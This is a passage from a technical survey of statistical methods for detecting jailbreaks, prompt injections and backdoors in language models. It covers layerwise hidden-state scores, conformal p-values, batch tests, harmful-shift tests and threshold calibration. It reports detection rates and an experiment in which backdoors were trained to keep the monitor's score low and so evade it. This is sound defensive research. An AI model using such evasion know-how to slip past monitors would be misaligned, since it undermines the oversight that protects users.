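All the tests described so far give one result for a whole batch. By the time a company has collected 300 prompts, its model has usually answered them, and an alarm doesn't show which ones are attacks. A detector that scores each prompt on arrival can withhold the answer to one suspicious prompt and let the others through. It still needs clean data, but only to learn which scores ordinary inputs usually get.

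### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built such a detector, called LCF, in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. LCF is based on the idea that the hidden state of an ordinary prompt changes smoothly from one layer to the next, whereas an attack has to redirect the computation, which causes unusual jumps. LCF reads the hidden states while the model processes the prompt, before it produces any output, and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

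Let $h_\ell$ be the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$. LCF first computes the differences between successive layers,

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell .$$

It then measures how unusual each difference is with a form of the Mahalanobis distance. For a vector $x$ and a distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this distance is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)} .$$

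It counts a deviation in units of the usual spread and allows for correlations between coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, however, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from the 200 clean examples that LCF uses. At this stage LCF therefore ignores the correlations and keeps only the mean $\mu_{\ell,j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ of each coordinate $j$:

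$$s_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2} .$$

Each prompt now has one score per layer, 28 to 48 in all. LCF puts these scores on a common scale and combines them into a single number $D$ with a second Mahalanobis distance, this time including the correlations between layers. Min and colleagues stabilise the covariance matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The correlations greatly affect $D$. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on clean prompts. If both scores are two standard deviations above average, $D$ is 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, $D$ is 6.3, because clean prompts almost never produce that pattern.

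To set the threshold, Min and colleagues score each of the 200 clean examples using a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199. If the matrix were fitted to the example being scored, the score would be too low. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these leave-one-out scores, for an intended false-alarm rate of 10%. When a prompt's score exceeds the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message.

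They tested jailbreaks on four unmodified models:

| Prompts that LCF flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DAN" templates (act as an unrestricted AI) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG (an optimised string of gibberish) | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
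| Ordinary prompts (false alarms) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

Prompt injections hide instructions in material that a model is asked to process. LCF flagged every injection whose instructions were ordinary text, both in emails and in questions about code, with false alarm rates between 13% and 19%. When malicious code was hidden in other code, LCF missed 57% of the injections on Llama-3-8B but none on Qwen2.5-14B.

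The third kind of attack was the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Min and colleagues planted two behaviours in each model by seven methods. On average, 0.9% of the attacks still succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, with false alarms near 15%. The averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were 9.4% and 6.8%. Min and colleagues emphasise lower averages of 4.2% and 1.3%, each of which leaves out one case in which about 77% of attacks succeeded. In those two cases the model showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts too, so there was little difference to detect, but a defender would not know to leave such a model out.

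Using every layer protects against a poor choice of layer. A version that monitored only the third layer from the end missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, where the signal often lay further forward. This single-layer version was also easier to evade. Min and colleagues trained backdoors on Llama-3-8B to keep $D$ low. At a moderate strength of this training, between 0% and 15.5% of attacks got past LCF, depending on the method, compared with 35% to 98.5% for the single-layer version. At the highest strength, one method got 76.5% of attacks past LCF. They did not test jailbreaks or injections written to evade LCF.

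False alarms are the main obstacle to using LCF on real traffic. If 10 of 10,000 prompts to Llama-3-8B were DAN jailbreaks, LCF would stop about nine of them and roughly 1,300 ordinary prompts. The clean examples also have to match the traffic. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions did not work for emails or code, so a company would need a new calibration set for each type of use.

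### A p-value for each input

A percentile of clean scores is a reasonable threshold, but it comes with no guarantee unless the defender separates the data used to fit the score from the data used to calibrate it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split the clean data in two for this reason. The first part fits a score function $s$, which can be any outlier detector. The second part supplies $n$ calibration scores, and a new input's p-value is its rank among them. If high scores are unusual,

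$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(X_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1} .$$

With 200 calibration inputs, a prompt whose score is exceeded by four of them has a p-value of 5/201, or about 0.025. For an ordinary input the guarantee is

$$\Pr\,[\,p(X)\le t\,]\le t \quad\text{for every } t .$$

The proof uses the same exchangeability argument, because a conformal p-value is in effect a permutation test with a batch of one. Attacks among the calibration inputs would undermine the proof, as they would for a batch test.

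The probability in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a company has only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that, if scores are continuous, the false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 100 calibration inputs and a limit of 10%, about one company in 18 would have a true rate above 15%. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. For a share of 90% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

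The same formula casts doubt on Min and colleagues' view that LCF's excess false alarms come from chance variation with 200 examples. With a properly calibrated threshold, the false-alarm rate would vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Chance should then put some models below 10%, but all four averages are above it, and 22% is far outside the expected range. A systematic cause seems more likely. The leave-one-out step re-estimates only the covariance matrix, while the means and standard deviations of the coordinates still come from all 200 examples, which makes those examples look slightly more ordinary than new prompts. *SALLIE* (2026), another detector that reads hidden states without generating an answer, also calibrates its threshold on validation data. It reports the resulting false-alarm rate on test data but does not guarantee a rate.

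Conformal p-values can also be used to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged. To limit it to 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.1k/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. This guarantee is an advantage over the per-input contributions to a batch statistic, which only rank the inputs.

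However, the procedure needs very small p-values. In a batch of 300, a lone attack must have a p-value of at most 0.00033, which is impossible with fewer than 2,999 calibration inputs. With fifteen attacks, each needs a p-value of at most 0.005, so 200 calibration inputs are just enough if every attack scores above all of them.

### The reply from batch testing

Accurate calibration cannot help if attacks and ordinary inputs have similar scores. Sun and Lampert's *KS(conf)*, an early argument for testing batches, gives a limit for any test that judges inputs one at a time. Such a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of attacks and ordinary inputs. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event.

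One study of the confidence that an image classifier reports for its chosen label tested five classifiers on photographs of animals from unfamiliar classes. The total variation distance between the distribution of confidence scores on these photographs and the usual distribution was between 0.09 and 0.19, depending on the classifier. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test of one score at a time could therefore detect at most 14% to 24% of the photographs.

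KS(conf) compares the confidence scores of a whole batch with those of a reference set, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It first replaces each score with the share of reference scores below it, so that an ordinary batch is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The alarm threshold for the largest gap from an even spread is then approximately

$$\theta_\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2m}} .$$

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the gap must exceed 0.51 to raise an alarm in a batch of 10, but only 0.05 in a batch of 1,000. With batches of 1,000 images, KS(conf) detected every kind of change listed in the paper's summary of results, including the unfamiliar animals. These batches consisted entirely of changed images, and none contained adversarial attacks.

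Some changes can't be detected from single inputs. Sun and Lampert simulated a fault in which a camera sends the same image repeatedly. If that image is ordinary, a single-input test can do no better than chance, because no individual copy is unusual. KS(conf) detected the lack of variety in batches of about 30 images.

A simple calculation shows how much a batch can gain. Suppose a score has a variance of 1 and a known mean of 0 on clean inputs, and attacks raise it by 0.3 standard deviations. A one-sided test at a 5% false-alarm rate has a threshold of 1.645 for one input. For a batch of $m$ independent inputs with attack fraction $\eta$, the average multiplied by $\sqrt m$ has the same threshold, and the power is

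$$1-\Phi\big(1.645-0.3\,\eta\sqrt m\big).$$

| What the defender tests | Power |
|---|---|
| One attack | 9% |
| A batch of 100 attacks | 91% |
| A batch of 100, of which 10 are attacks | 9% |

The batch test has this advantage because random variation in the scores largely cancels in the average, while the shift remains. The limit from total variation also applies to batches, but the distance grows with batch size, from 0.12 for one input to 0.87 for 100 attacks taken together. Mixing in ordinary inputs can cancel the whole gain. If only 10% of the inputs are attacks, the defender would need a batch of 10,000 to get back to 91%.

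The two false-alarm rates are not equivalent, because testing 100 ordinary inputs one at a time at 5% produces five false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 inputs to at most 5%, the defender must test each input at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The chance of detecting at least one of 100 attacks is then 13%, compared with a 91% chance of detecting them by testing the batch average.

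Single-input tests do better on conspicuous attacks. If one input in 100 is an attack that raises the score by four standard deviations, the batch average detects it 11% of the time. A single-input test catches it 99% of the time at the 5% false-alarm limit, and 76% of the time at the stricter limit of 0.05%. Which method is better therefore depends largely on the size of the effect on one input. DAN jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B appear conspicuous, with LCF's detection rate 79 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The margin was 14 points for harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a batch test would add more there.

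### Using a batch alarm to trigger inspection

A company can run both single-input and batch tests, with a strict limit for single prompts normally and a looser one after a batch alarm. Suppose attacks raise the score by two standard deviations. If the single-input limit is set to wrongly stop 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the test catches 14% of attacks. If it is set to wrongly stop 5%, the test catches 64%, and a company might accept that many wrongly stopped prompts for a few hours but not permanently. If 30 of 300 prompts are such attacks, the batch average sets off an alarm about 97% of the time.

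It would be convenient to build the batch test from the conformal p-values already at hand. Fisher's method does this by adding up $-2\log p$ over the batch and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution. It assumes independent p-values, but an unusually low set of calibration scores makes every new input look suspicious at once. Bates and colleagues show that in large samples the true false-alarm rate at a 5% limit approaches

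$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+m/n}}\right).$$

For a batch of 300 this is about 15% with 200 calibration inputs and 5.3% with 10,000. They also provide a corrected threshold.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested a combined system on language models. Their monitor, Persist-3, looks for new attack methods, so its null hypothesis is that a stream of attack prompts comes from one of several known methods. For each known method, it computes conformal p-values from the model's hidden states and averages $-\log p$ over the last 10 prompts. If even the best-fitting method fits poorly three times in a row, the monitor raises an alarm. From then on, the system sends every prompt in the stream to a stricter review, while an ordinary guardrail keeps checking prompts one at a time. Qian and colleagues set the alarm threshold using streams from known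 methods, so they do not rely on Fisher's assumption.

The experiment replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, including 1,729 that had originally succeeded. The guardrail MTK blocked 39.7% of the successful attacks on its own and 47.1% with Persist-3, while Prompt Guard 2, another guardrail, went from 30.4% to 37.4%. A second monitor, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream instead of over 10 prompts, raised the figures to 49.7% and 40.0%. The system intercepted five to eight more successful attacks for every 100 additional prompts that the monitors sent to review. These figures assume that the review always prevents the harmful answer. The streams contained only attack prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary customers' prompts a combined system would hold up.

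Qian and colleagues apply the stricter review starting with the prompt that triggers the alarm. A company might also want to re-examine the batch that caused the alarm, but the single-input guarantee no longer holds for that batch, because a harmless batch sets off an alarm only when its scores happen to be high. With a test on the average score at a 5% limit, the single-input false-alarm rate in a harmless batch that sets off the alarm rises from 5% to about 6% if the batch has 300 inputs, and to about 15% if it has 10. Inspecting prompts one at a time also won't help if each is harmless by itself, as in model extraction. The investigator then has to group the prompts by account or similarity and test the groups.

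## The view that only harmful shifts should raise an alarm

Investigating an alarm takes time, which the company wastes if the batch differs from the reference set for a harmless reason. The objection is to the null hypothesis $P = Q$, which all the batch tests described so far share. Live traffic never has exactly the same distribution as a stored sample, because customers come and go and popular apps change their prompt templates. The null hypothesis is therefore false before any attack begins, and a test that can detect every difference will reject it given enough data.

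### How a trivial difference becomes significant

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0.02 higher in live traffic than in the reference set. A simple test divides the difference between the two sample means by its standard error. The result, $z$, has an average value of

$$0.02\sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}},$$

and a two-sided test at a 5% limit raises an alarm when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

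| Inputs in each sample | Average $z$ | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.24 | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 4.47 | 99.4% |

The difference is equally trivial in every row. The 5% limit gives no protection because it applies only when the means are exactly equal. The MMD test with a Gaussian kernel has the same problem, because any difference between the distributions makes the true MMD positive, and the estimate converges to that value as the samples grow.

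Both samples have to grow for this to happen. With a batch of 300, the probability of an alarm cannot exceed about 6.4%, however large the reference set is. The extreme form of the objection therefore matters most to a company that compares whole months of traffic. But larger harmless shifts affect small batches too. If a new group of customers moved the mean by 0.2 standard deviations, a test with 10,000 reference inputs would raise an alarm on 93% of batches of 300, and would continue to do so every ten minutes.

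### Testing for worse performance

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and warn only when a chosen measure of risk, such as the model's error rate, rises significantly. Let $R_P$ be the model's average loss on ordinary inputs, $R_Q$ its average loss on new ones, and $\Delta$ the increase that the company is willing to tolerate. The null hypothesis becomes

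$$H_0: R_Q \le R_P + \Delta .$$

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines harm as an excessive rise in loss, averaged over the whole period since monitoring began.

However, measuring an error rate requires the correct answers, which are rarely available for live traffic. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) therefore tests for a change in the distribution of errors using only the inputs. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) use a different test, Detectron, which relies on the idea that a classifier is untrustworthy on inputs where its training data do not determine the answer.

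Detectron trains a second classifier to label the deployed classifier's training data correctly and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new inputs. If the training data largely determine how to classify the new inputs, it is hard to train the second classifier to disagree. Correct labels on the training data take priority over disagreement. With 50 new inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/51, so all 50 together count for less than one training example. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in sequence, each to disagree on the new inputs where all the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed classifier.

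Let $\phi_Q$ be the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagrees, and $\phi_P$ the same share for an equally large sample of unseen ordinary inputs. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \mathbb{E}[\phi_Q] \le \mathbb{E}[\phi_P].$$

Ginsberg and colleagues set the threshold by repeating the training on 100 clean samples and taking the 95th percentile of $\phi_P$. They stop each round of training early because a large network can eventually learn to disagree on every input, including clean ones. A variant of the test replaces the disagreement rate with the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions, which measures how uncertain those predictions are.

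They tested three shifts: newly collected photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, tissue scans from a different hospital, and heart patients from different places. The table gives power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue scans, 10 / 50 | Heart patients, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.24 / 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
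| One test per output probability | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.46 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.98 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.09 / 0.27 |

Detectron has a clear advantage with ten inputs. The MMD figures look unreliable, since MMD's power on the photographs fell from 24% to 5% as the sample grew. A more basic limitation is that all three shifts made the deployed model worse. The heart-disease model's area under the ROC curve, for example, fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The results show that Detectron can detect harmful shifts from few inputs, but they don't show how often it would ignore harmless ones, and ignoring those is the reason for using such a test.

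Detectron is also hard to apply to a language model. It needs a classification task with labelled training data, and it trains new classifiers for every batch. This is practical for a hospital's risk model, but it would take a lot of compute for a large language model that receives a new batch every ten minutes.

### Testing for more outliers

A company without labels can define "worse" as "containing more unusual inputs". *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes such a test, called D-SOS. Its null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference set. The user supplies an outlier score, which may measure how isolated an input is or how uncertain the model is about it. A score like LCF's could be used for a language model's hidden states.

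The statistic is a weighted area under the ROC curve that gives more weight to high scores. With a large reference set it has a simple form. Let $U_j$ be the share of reference scores below the score of batch input $j$. Then

$$T=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{U_j^3}{3}.$$

An input with a typical score ($U_j=0.5$) contributes about 0.04 to this average, and one that outscores the whole reference set contributes 0.33. For an ordinary batch $T$ averages 1/12, so the null hypothesis is

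$$H_0: \mathbb{E}[T]\le \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

The test is one-sided, so a batch with fewer outliers than usual never counts as worse. The threshold can come from permutations or from a normal approximation. If a batch of 300 contains 15 attacks that score higher than every input in a large reference set, the approximation gives a power of about 70%.

D-SOS can avoid alarms over harmless differences, as tests on measurements of 150 iris flowers show. A classifier-based test rejected equality between two random parts of the data with a p-value of about 0.004, but D-SOS found no evidence that the second part was worse, whether it used scores based on isolation, prediction error or uncertainty. However, the choice of score determines what counts as harm. In another split, the second part contained only typical flowers. D-SOS raised no concern with the isolation score, but it did with the error and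 uncertainty scores, because some typical flowers lie near the boundary between two species.

D-SOS narrows the range of differences that cause an alarm, but it does not fully answer the large-sample objection. Its null hypothesis has no margin above 1/12. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, a batch in which an extra 0.5% of inputs outscore the reference set would cause an alarm about 90% of the time. If those inputs were harmless, the test would still be raising alarms over differences that don't matter. Detectron's null hypothesis has no margin either.

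D-SOS also did worse than the energy test on the simulated shift that most resembles a rare attack, in which 1%, 2% or 4% of the batch came from a cluster absent from the reference set. The energy test is related to the MMD test and checks whether two distributions are equal. Kamulete's statistic is robust, meaning that a few extreme inputs have limited influence on it. This reduces false alarms but is a disadvantage when those inputs are the attack.

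### Testing whether the distance exceeds a tolerance

Distribution closeness testing puts the margin into the null hypothesis:

$$H_0: d(P,Q)\le\Delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions. Setting $\Delta=0$ gives the ordinary two-sample test. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, extend this idea from simple discrete data to images and other complex data. They start from the MMD but find that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easily a test separates them. With samples of 50, pairs with larger average similarities within each distribution tended to give smaller p-values. Their distance, the norm-adaptive MMD (NAMMD), corrects for this. With a Gaussian kernel it is

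$$\mathrm{NAMMD}(P,Q)=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)}{4-\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]-\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]} .$$

The denominator lies between 2 and 4, so the correction can at most double the distance of one pair relative to another with the same MMD. In the six-number example from the introduction, the estimated squared MMD of 1.15 becomes a NAMMD of about 0.55. The gain in power over a closeness test on the plain MMD was modest, between 0.3 and 2.7 percentage points on average across five datasets.

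A permutation test cannot calibrate a test of this hypothesis. The distributions may differ even when the null hypothesis is true, so exchanging reference and batch inputs changes the joint distribution of the data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues instead use the approximately normal distribution of the estimate when the true distance is exactly $\Delta$. For two samples of size $m$ and a 5% limit, the threshold is

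$$\Delta+\frac{1.645\,\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ measures the estimate's chance variation. The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and assumes independent inputs. The sample size that guarantees a given power grows with the inverse square of the excess over $\Delta$, so halving that excess quadruples it.

To choose $\Delta$, they suggest measuring the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. If no such pair exists, the user can add noise to one dataset, choosing the largest amount that still seems negligible. They tried the first approach on features from a ResNet-50 classifier, sorting 1,000 classes into ten groups by how much the classifier's confidence changed between ImageNet and a newer collection of photographs. They used one group to set $\Delta$. With 150 images per sample, the test raised alarms at about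 the 5% limit for groups with the same or a smaller change, and more often for groups with a larger change. The distance between features, measured without labels, roughly tracked the change in the classifier's behaviour.

### A tolerance for language model outputs

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply a tolerance to a language model's behaviour. They have in mind a regulator or developer who wants to know whether an updated model still behaves like the version that passed a safety evaluation. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. With $S$ and $S'$ for the distributions of scores from the old and new versions, the null hypothesis is

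$$H_0: D(S,S')\le\Delta .$$

The distance $D$ is the largest difference in mean output that any function from a chosen class of small neural networks can produce between the two sets of scores. The test accumulates evidence prompt by prompt and discounts each step by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, so a difference within the tolerance can trigger an alarm only by chance.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to varying degrees and tested the altered versions with at most 2,000 prompts per run. With no tolerance, the test detected nearly 80% of cases even for the least altered versions, while false alarms stayed below 5%. They then trained the original model further on five sets of ordinary tasks, which made its answers more toxic. They used a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the distance between the original model and itself under different sampling settings. At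 tolerances this low, the test detected all five further-trained models in every run. Detection fell as the tolerance approached each model's true distance, as it should.

The loose tolerance was 0.076, the distance between the original model and one that someone had trained to refuse less often. Surprisingly, one of the five models trained on ordinary tasks was further from the original than the model trained to refuse less. Intuition about which changes are large is therefore a poor basis for choosing a tolerance.

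The audit compares two models' scores on the same prompts, whereas an attack monitor compares one model's activations on two sets of prompts. The neural network in the test could in principle take a hidden state of 4,096 numbers instead of a single score, but it would probably need far more data to learn a useful function. The audit also uses a fresh pair of scores at every step. A monitor built the same way would use up one reference input for each new prompt, so at 300 prompts every ten minutes, a reference set of 10,000 inputs would run out in less than six hours.

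The NAMMD test avoids this drawback and could run on hidden states without modification. Either way, the defender would need to know how to interpret a given distance between hidden states. The defender could compare periods of traffic that investigators have already found harmless, such as weekdays and weekends, and set $\Delta$ to the largest distance between them, but would then have to check that real attacks exceed it. None of these studies tests a tolerance on a language model's hidden states.

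### What a tolerance can hide

That check may well fail, because a rare attack can be a smaller shift than a harmless change of topic. If a share $\eta$ of the batch comes from an attack distribution $A$ and the rest from $P$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\eta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A).$$

The same formula applies when a share of the traffic moves to a new topic. Suppose the attacks and the new topic are equally far from ordinary traffic. Attacks making up 5% of prompts then produce a sixteenth of the squared MMD produced by moving 20% of prompts to the new topic. A tolerance wide enough to allow that topic change would also let through attacks making up as much as 20% of prompts.

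More data would not help a closeness test detect the 5% attack, because the company's tolerance in effect treats the attack as acceptable. As the samples grow, the probability that this test raises an alarm falls towards zero, whereas a test of equality with a characteristic kernel eventually detects the attack.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and ones that the PGD attack had altered by up to 4 of 255 intensity levels. They then tested alterations of 1 to 10 levels, with 1,500 images per sample, and found that NAMMD distinguished the attack strengths better than the MMD did. This works well for grading attacks, but it would be dangerous as an alarm because every attack at or below 4 levels falls within the tolerance, including the strength used in the main USAD experiment.

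A test that defines harm by performance may miss model extraction, because the attacker wants accurate answers and gets them, so the error rate need not rise. For jailbreaks, the company could measure the share of harmful answers. Harmless changes of topic should affect this share much less than they affect the hidden states, so the tolerance could be tighter. But someone has to score the answers, which is possible only after the model has produced them. Richter and colleagues add that reliable scores do not yet exist for some behaviours, such as deception, and that their audit is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

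A company defending against jailbreaks could keep the test of equality as a low-compute first stage, then score the answers to decide whether an alarm deserves a full investigation. A better-matched reference set would also reduce alarms from harmless shifts, without requiring the company to declare any difference acceptable.

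## How the false-alarm rate is calibrated, and when the calibration fails

A defender needs a threshold that the test statistic rarely exceeds on clean traffic, whichever difference the test measures. The three main ways to set it are to permute the reference and batch inputs together, to compare clean samples with one another, and to use a formula for how the statistic behaves in large samples.

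### Three routes to a threshold

| Route | What has to hold | Extra clean data | Work for each new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reference and batch inputs are exchangeable when there is no attack | None | One calculation per shuffle |
| Clean-versus-clean | The calibration batches behave like clean live batches | One batch per calibration run | One calculation |
| Large-sample formula | The samples are large enough and meet the formula's conditions | None | One calculation |

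The condition for permutation applies to everything that goes into the statistic. If a company sets the kernel bandwidth from the reference inputs alone, those inputs shape the statistic and the batch inputs do not, so the labels carry some information even in clean traffic. The company can avoid this by setting the bandwidth from the pooled data or from separate clean data, or by recomputing it for every shuffle. The same problem arises in USAD if the defender follows Zhou and colleagues' description and estimates the weighting matrix by resampling the reference set instead of using separate clean images.

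Permutation takes more computation than the other methods. Zhou and colleagues reduce this by computing the similarity of every pair of inputs once, so each shuffle only changes which similarities they add together.

Clean-versus-clean calibration needs more clean data than a permutation test but less computation per live batch. A company that calibrates on 300 clean batches of 300 prompts, with no prompt shared between batches, needs 90,000 clean prompts besides the reference set. The threshold is then fixed, so the company computes the statistic only once per live batch. But the threshold is an estimate. With 300 independent calibration batches and a limit of 5%, the true false-alarm rate varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. A company that gets an inaccurate threshold keeps it until the next calibration, whereas a permutation test draws new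 shuffles for every batch.

Formulas need no extra data or repeated computation, but they are hard to trust for these statistics. When $P = Q$, the MMD estimate in large samples follows a weighted sum of squared normal variables, but the weights depend on the unknown distribution of the activations. For likelihood-ratio statistics such as SparKer's, the textbook formula is a chi-squared distribution, which assumes that the data could in principle determine every parameter. This assumption fails when there is no attack, because the best height for every kernel is then zero, and a kernel of zero height can sit anywhere without changing the model. Grosso and colleagues calibrate all their tests empirically, including competing tests that have a formula, because they consider such formulas generally unreliable for small samples of unequal size.

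Formulas also tend to be least accurate when the intended false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the statistic is the average of 300 scores with a known exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. If the company sets the threshold as if the average were normally distributed, the true rate is 5.3% when the intended rate is 5%, but about 1.5 times the intended rate when that rate is one in 720.

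### SparKer's calibration stage

SparKer fits a new model to every batch and combines results from several kernel widths, so neither a formula nor a simple percentile gives its threshold. Grosso and colleagues calibrate it in two rounds:

1. Assemble $N$ clean batches of the same size as a live batch. They used 300.
2. For each clean batch, train the model from scratch on that batch and the reference set, and record the statistic $t$ at each of the $r$ saved kernel widths.
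3. At each width, compare the batch's $t$ with the values from all the clean batches to get a p-value. Each clean batch now has $r$ p-values.
4. Combine these into the single number $T$, which averages the strongest evidence at any width with the mean evidence over all widths.
5. Train on the live batch in the same way, turn its $r$ statistics into p-values by comparison with the clean batches, and compute its $T$.
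6. Compare this $T$ with the $N$ clean values of $T$ to get the final p-value.

The last step is necessary because $T$ contains the smallest of several p-values, which is small more often than any one of them. If a company ran ten independent tests on a clean batch and raised an alarm whenever the smallest p-value was at most 0.05, its false-alarm rate would be

$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\% .$$

SparKer's p-values are not independent, because neighbouring widths come from the same training run, so the true false-alarm rate would lie between 5% and 40%. The defender cannot easily calculate this rate, but the clean batches were tested at the same ten widths, with the same dependence between the p-values. Ranking the live $T$ among the clean batches' values therefore corrects for both the number of widths and the dependence.

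Suppose a batch has p-values of 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 at five widths. The smallest is below 0.05. The strongest evidence is $-\log 0.04 = 3.22$, the mean over the five widths is 1.81, and $T$ is 2.51. If 45 of the 300 clean batches have a $T$ at least that large, the final p-value is 46/301, or 0.15, and the test raises no alarm.

A Bonferroni correction for the number of widths would also keep the false-alarm rate within its limit. But the smallest p-value that 300 clean batches can give is 1/301, and with 16 or more widths the corrected limit is lower than that, so the test would never raise an alarm. Grosso and colleagues also apply their rule to the rival tests, for instance to combine the results of a neighbour-distance test run with 5, 20, 100 and 200 neighbours.

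The "+1" in the p-value matters more here than in an ordinary permutation test. Grosso and colleagues omit it from their algorithm box but include it in the formula in their appendix. If the box is followed as written, a batch gets a p-value of zero at any width where its $t$ exceeds all the clean values. One such width is enough to make $T$ infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the final p-value is then also zero. A clean batch has a 1 in 301 chance of this at each width, or up to 3.3% over ten widths. Lowering $\alpha$ would not remove these false alarms, because zero is below every limit. With the "+1" in both rounds, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, and a company that wants a stricter limit has to run more calibration batches.

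The calibration is still slightly approximate because the live batch is ranked against the 300 clean batches, while each clean batch is ranked without the live batch. To make the guarantee exact, the defender would rank all 301 batches together at each width before computing any $T$. This would change each batch's rank by at most one place.

### Statistics fitted to the data

SparKer retrains 300 times because a fitted model always finds some difference between the two samples it was fitted to. Suppose a company trains a classifier to separate a clean batch from the reference set, then runs a permutation test on the same inputs without retraining. The classifier can memorise which inputs belong to the batch. Shuffling the labels breaks the match between the labels and what the classifier memorised, so hardly any shuffle gives a test statistic close to the observed one, and the test would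 raise an alarm on nearly every clean batch.

Cheng and Cloninger avoid this by splitting the data into training and test halves. The classifier is trained without the held-out inputs and then fixed. If $P = Q$, the labels of the held-out inputs are exchangeable, so the permutation test is valid however badly the classifier has overfitted.

Refitting the model on each clean calibration batch lets the test use all the data. The model can fit chance patterns in these batches just as it can in the test batch, so the threshold already allows for overfitting. Grosso and colleagues note that a kernel may settle on a chance cluster instead of the anomaly. This lowers power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because it happens equally often during calibration. Detectron relies on the same principle when it trains new classifiers on 100 clean samples to set its threshold.

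A defender could also refit the model for every shuffle of a permutation test, which would save the clean data used for calibration. But with 719 shuffles and a new batch every hour, each training run would have to finish in five seconds. Clean-versus-clean calibration does its training runs in advance, so each live batch needs only one more. The defender has to fix the number of kernels, the training time and the cap on the heights before calibration and keep them fixed afterwards. Adjusting them after seeing a live batch would add a fitting step that the clean runs did not include.

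### Measured false-alarm rates

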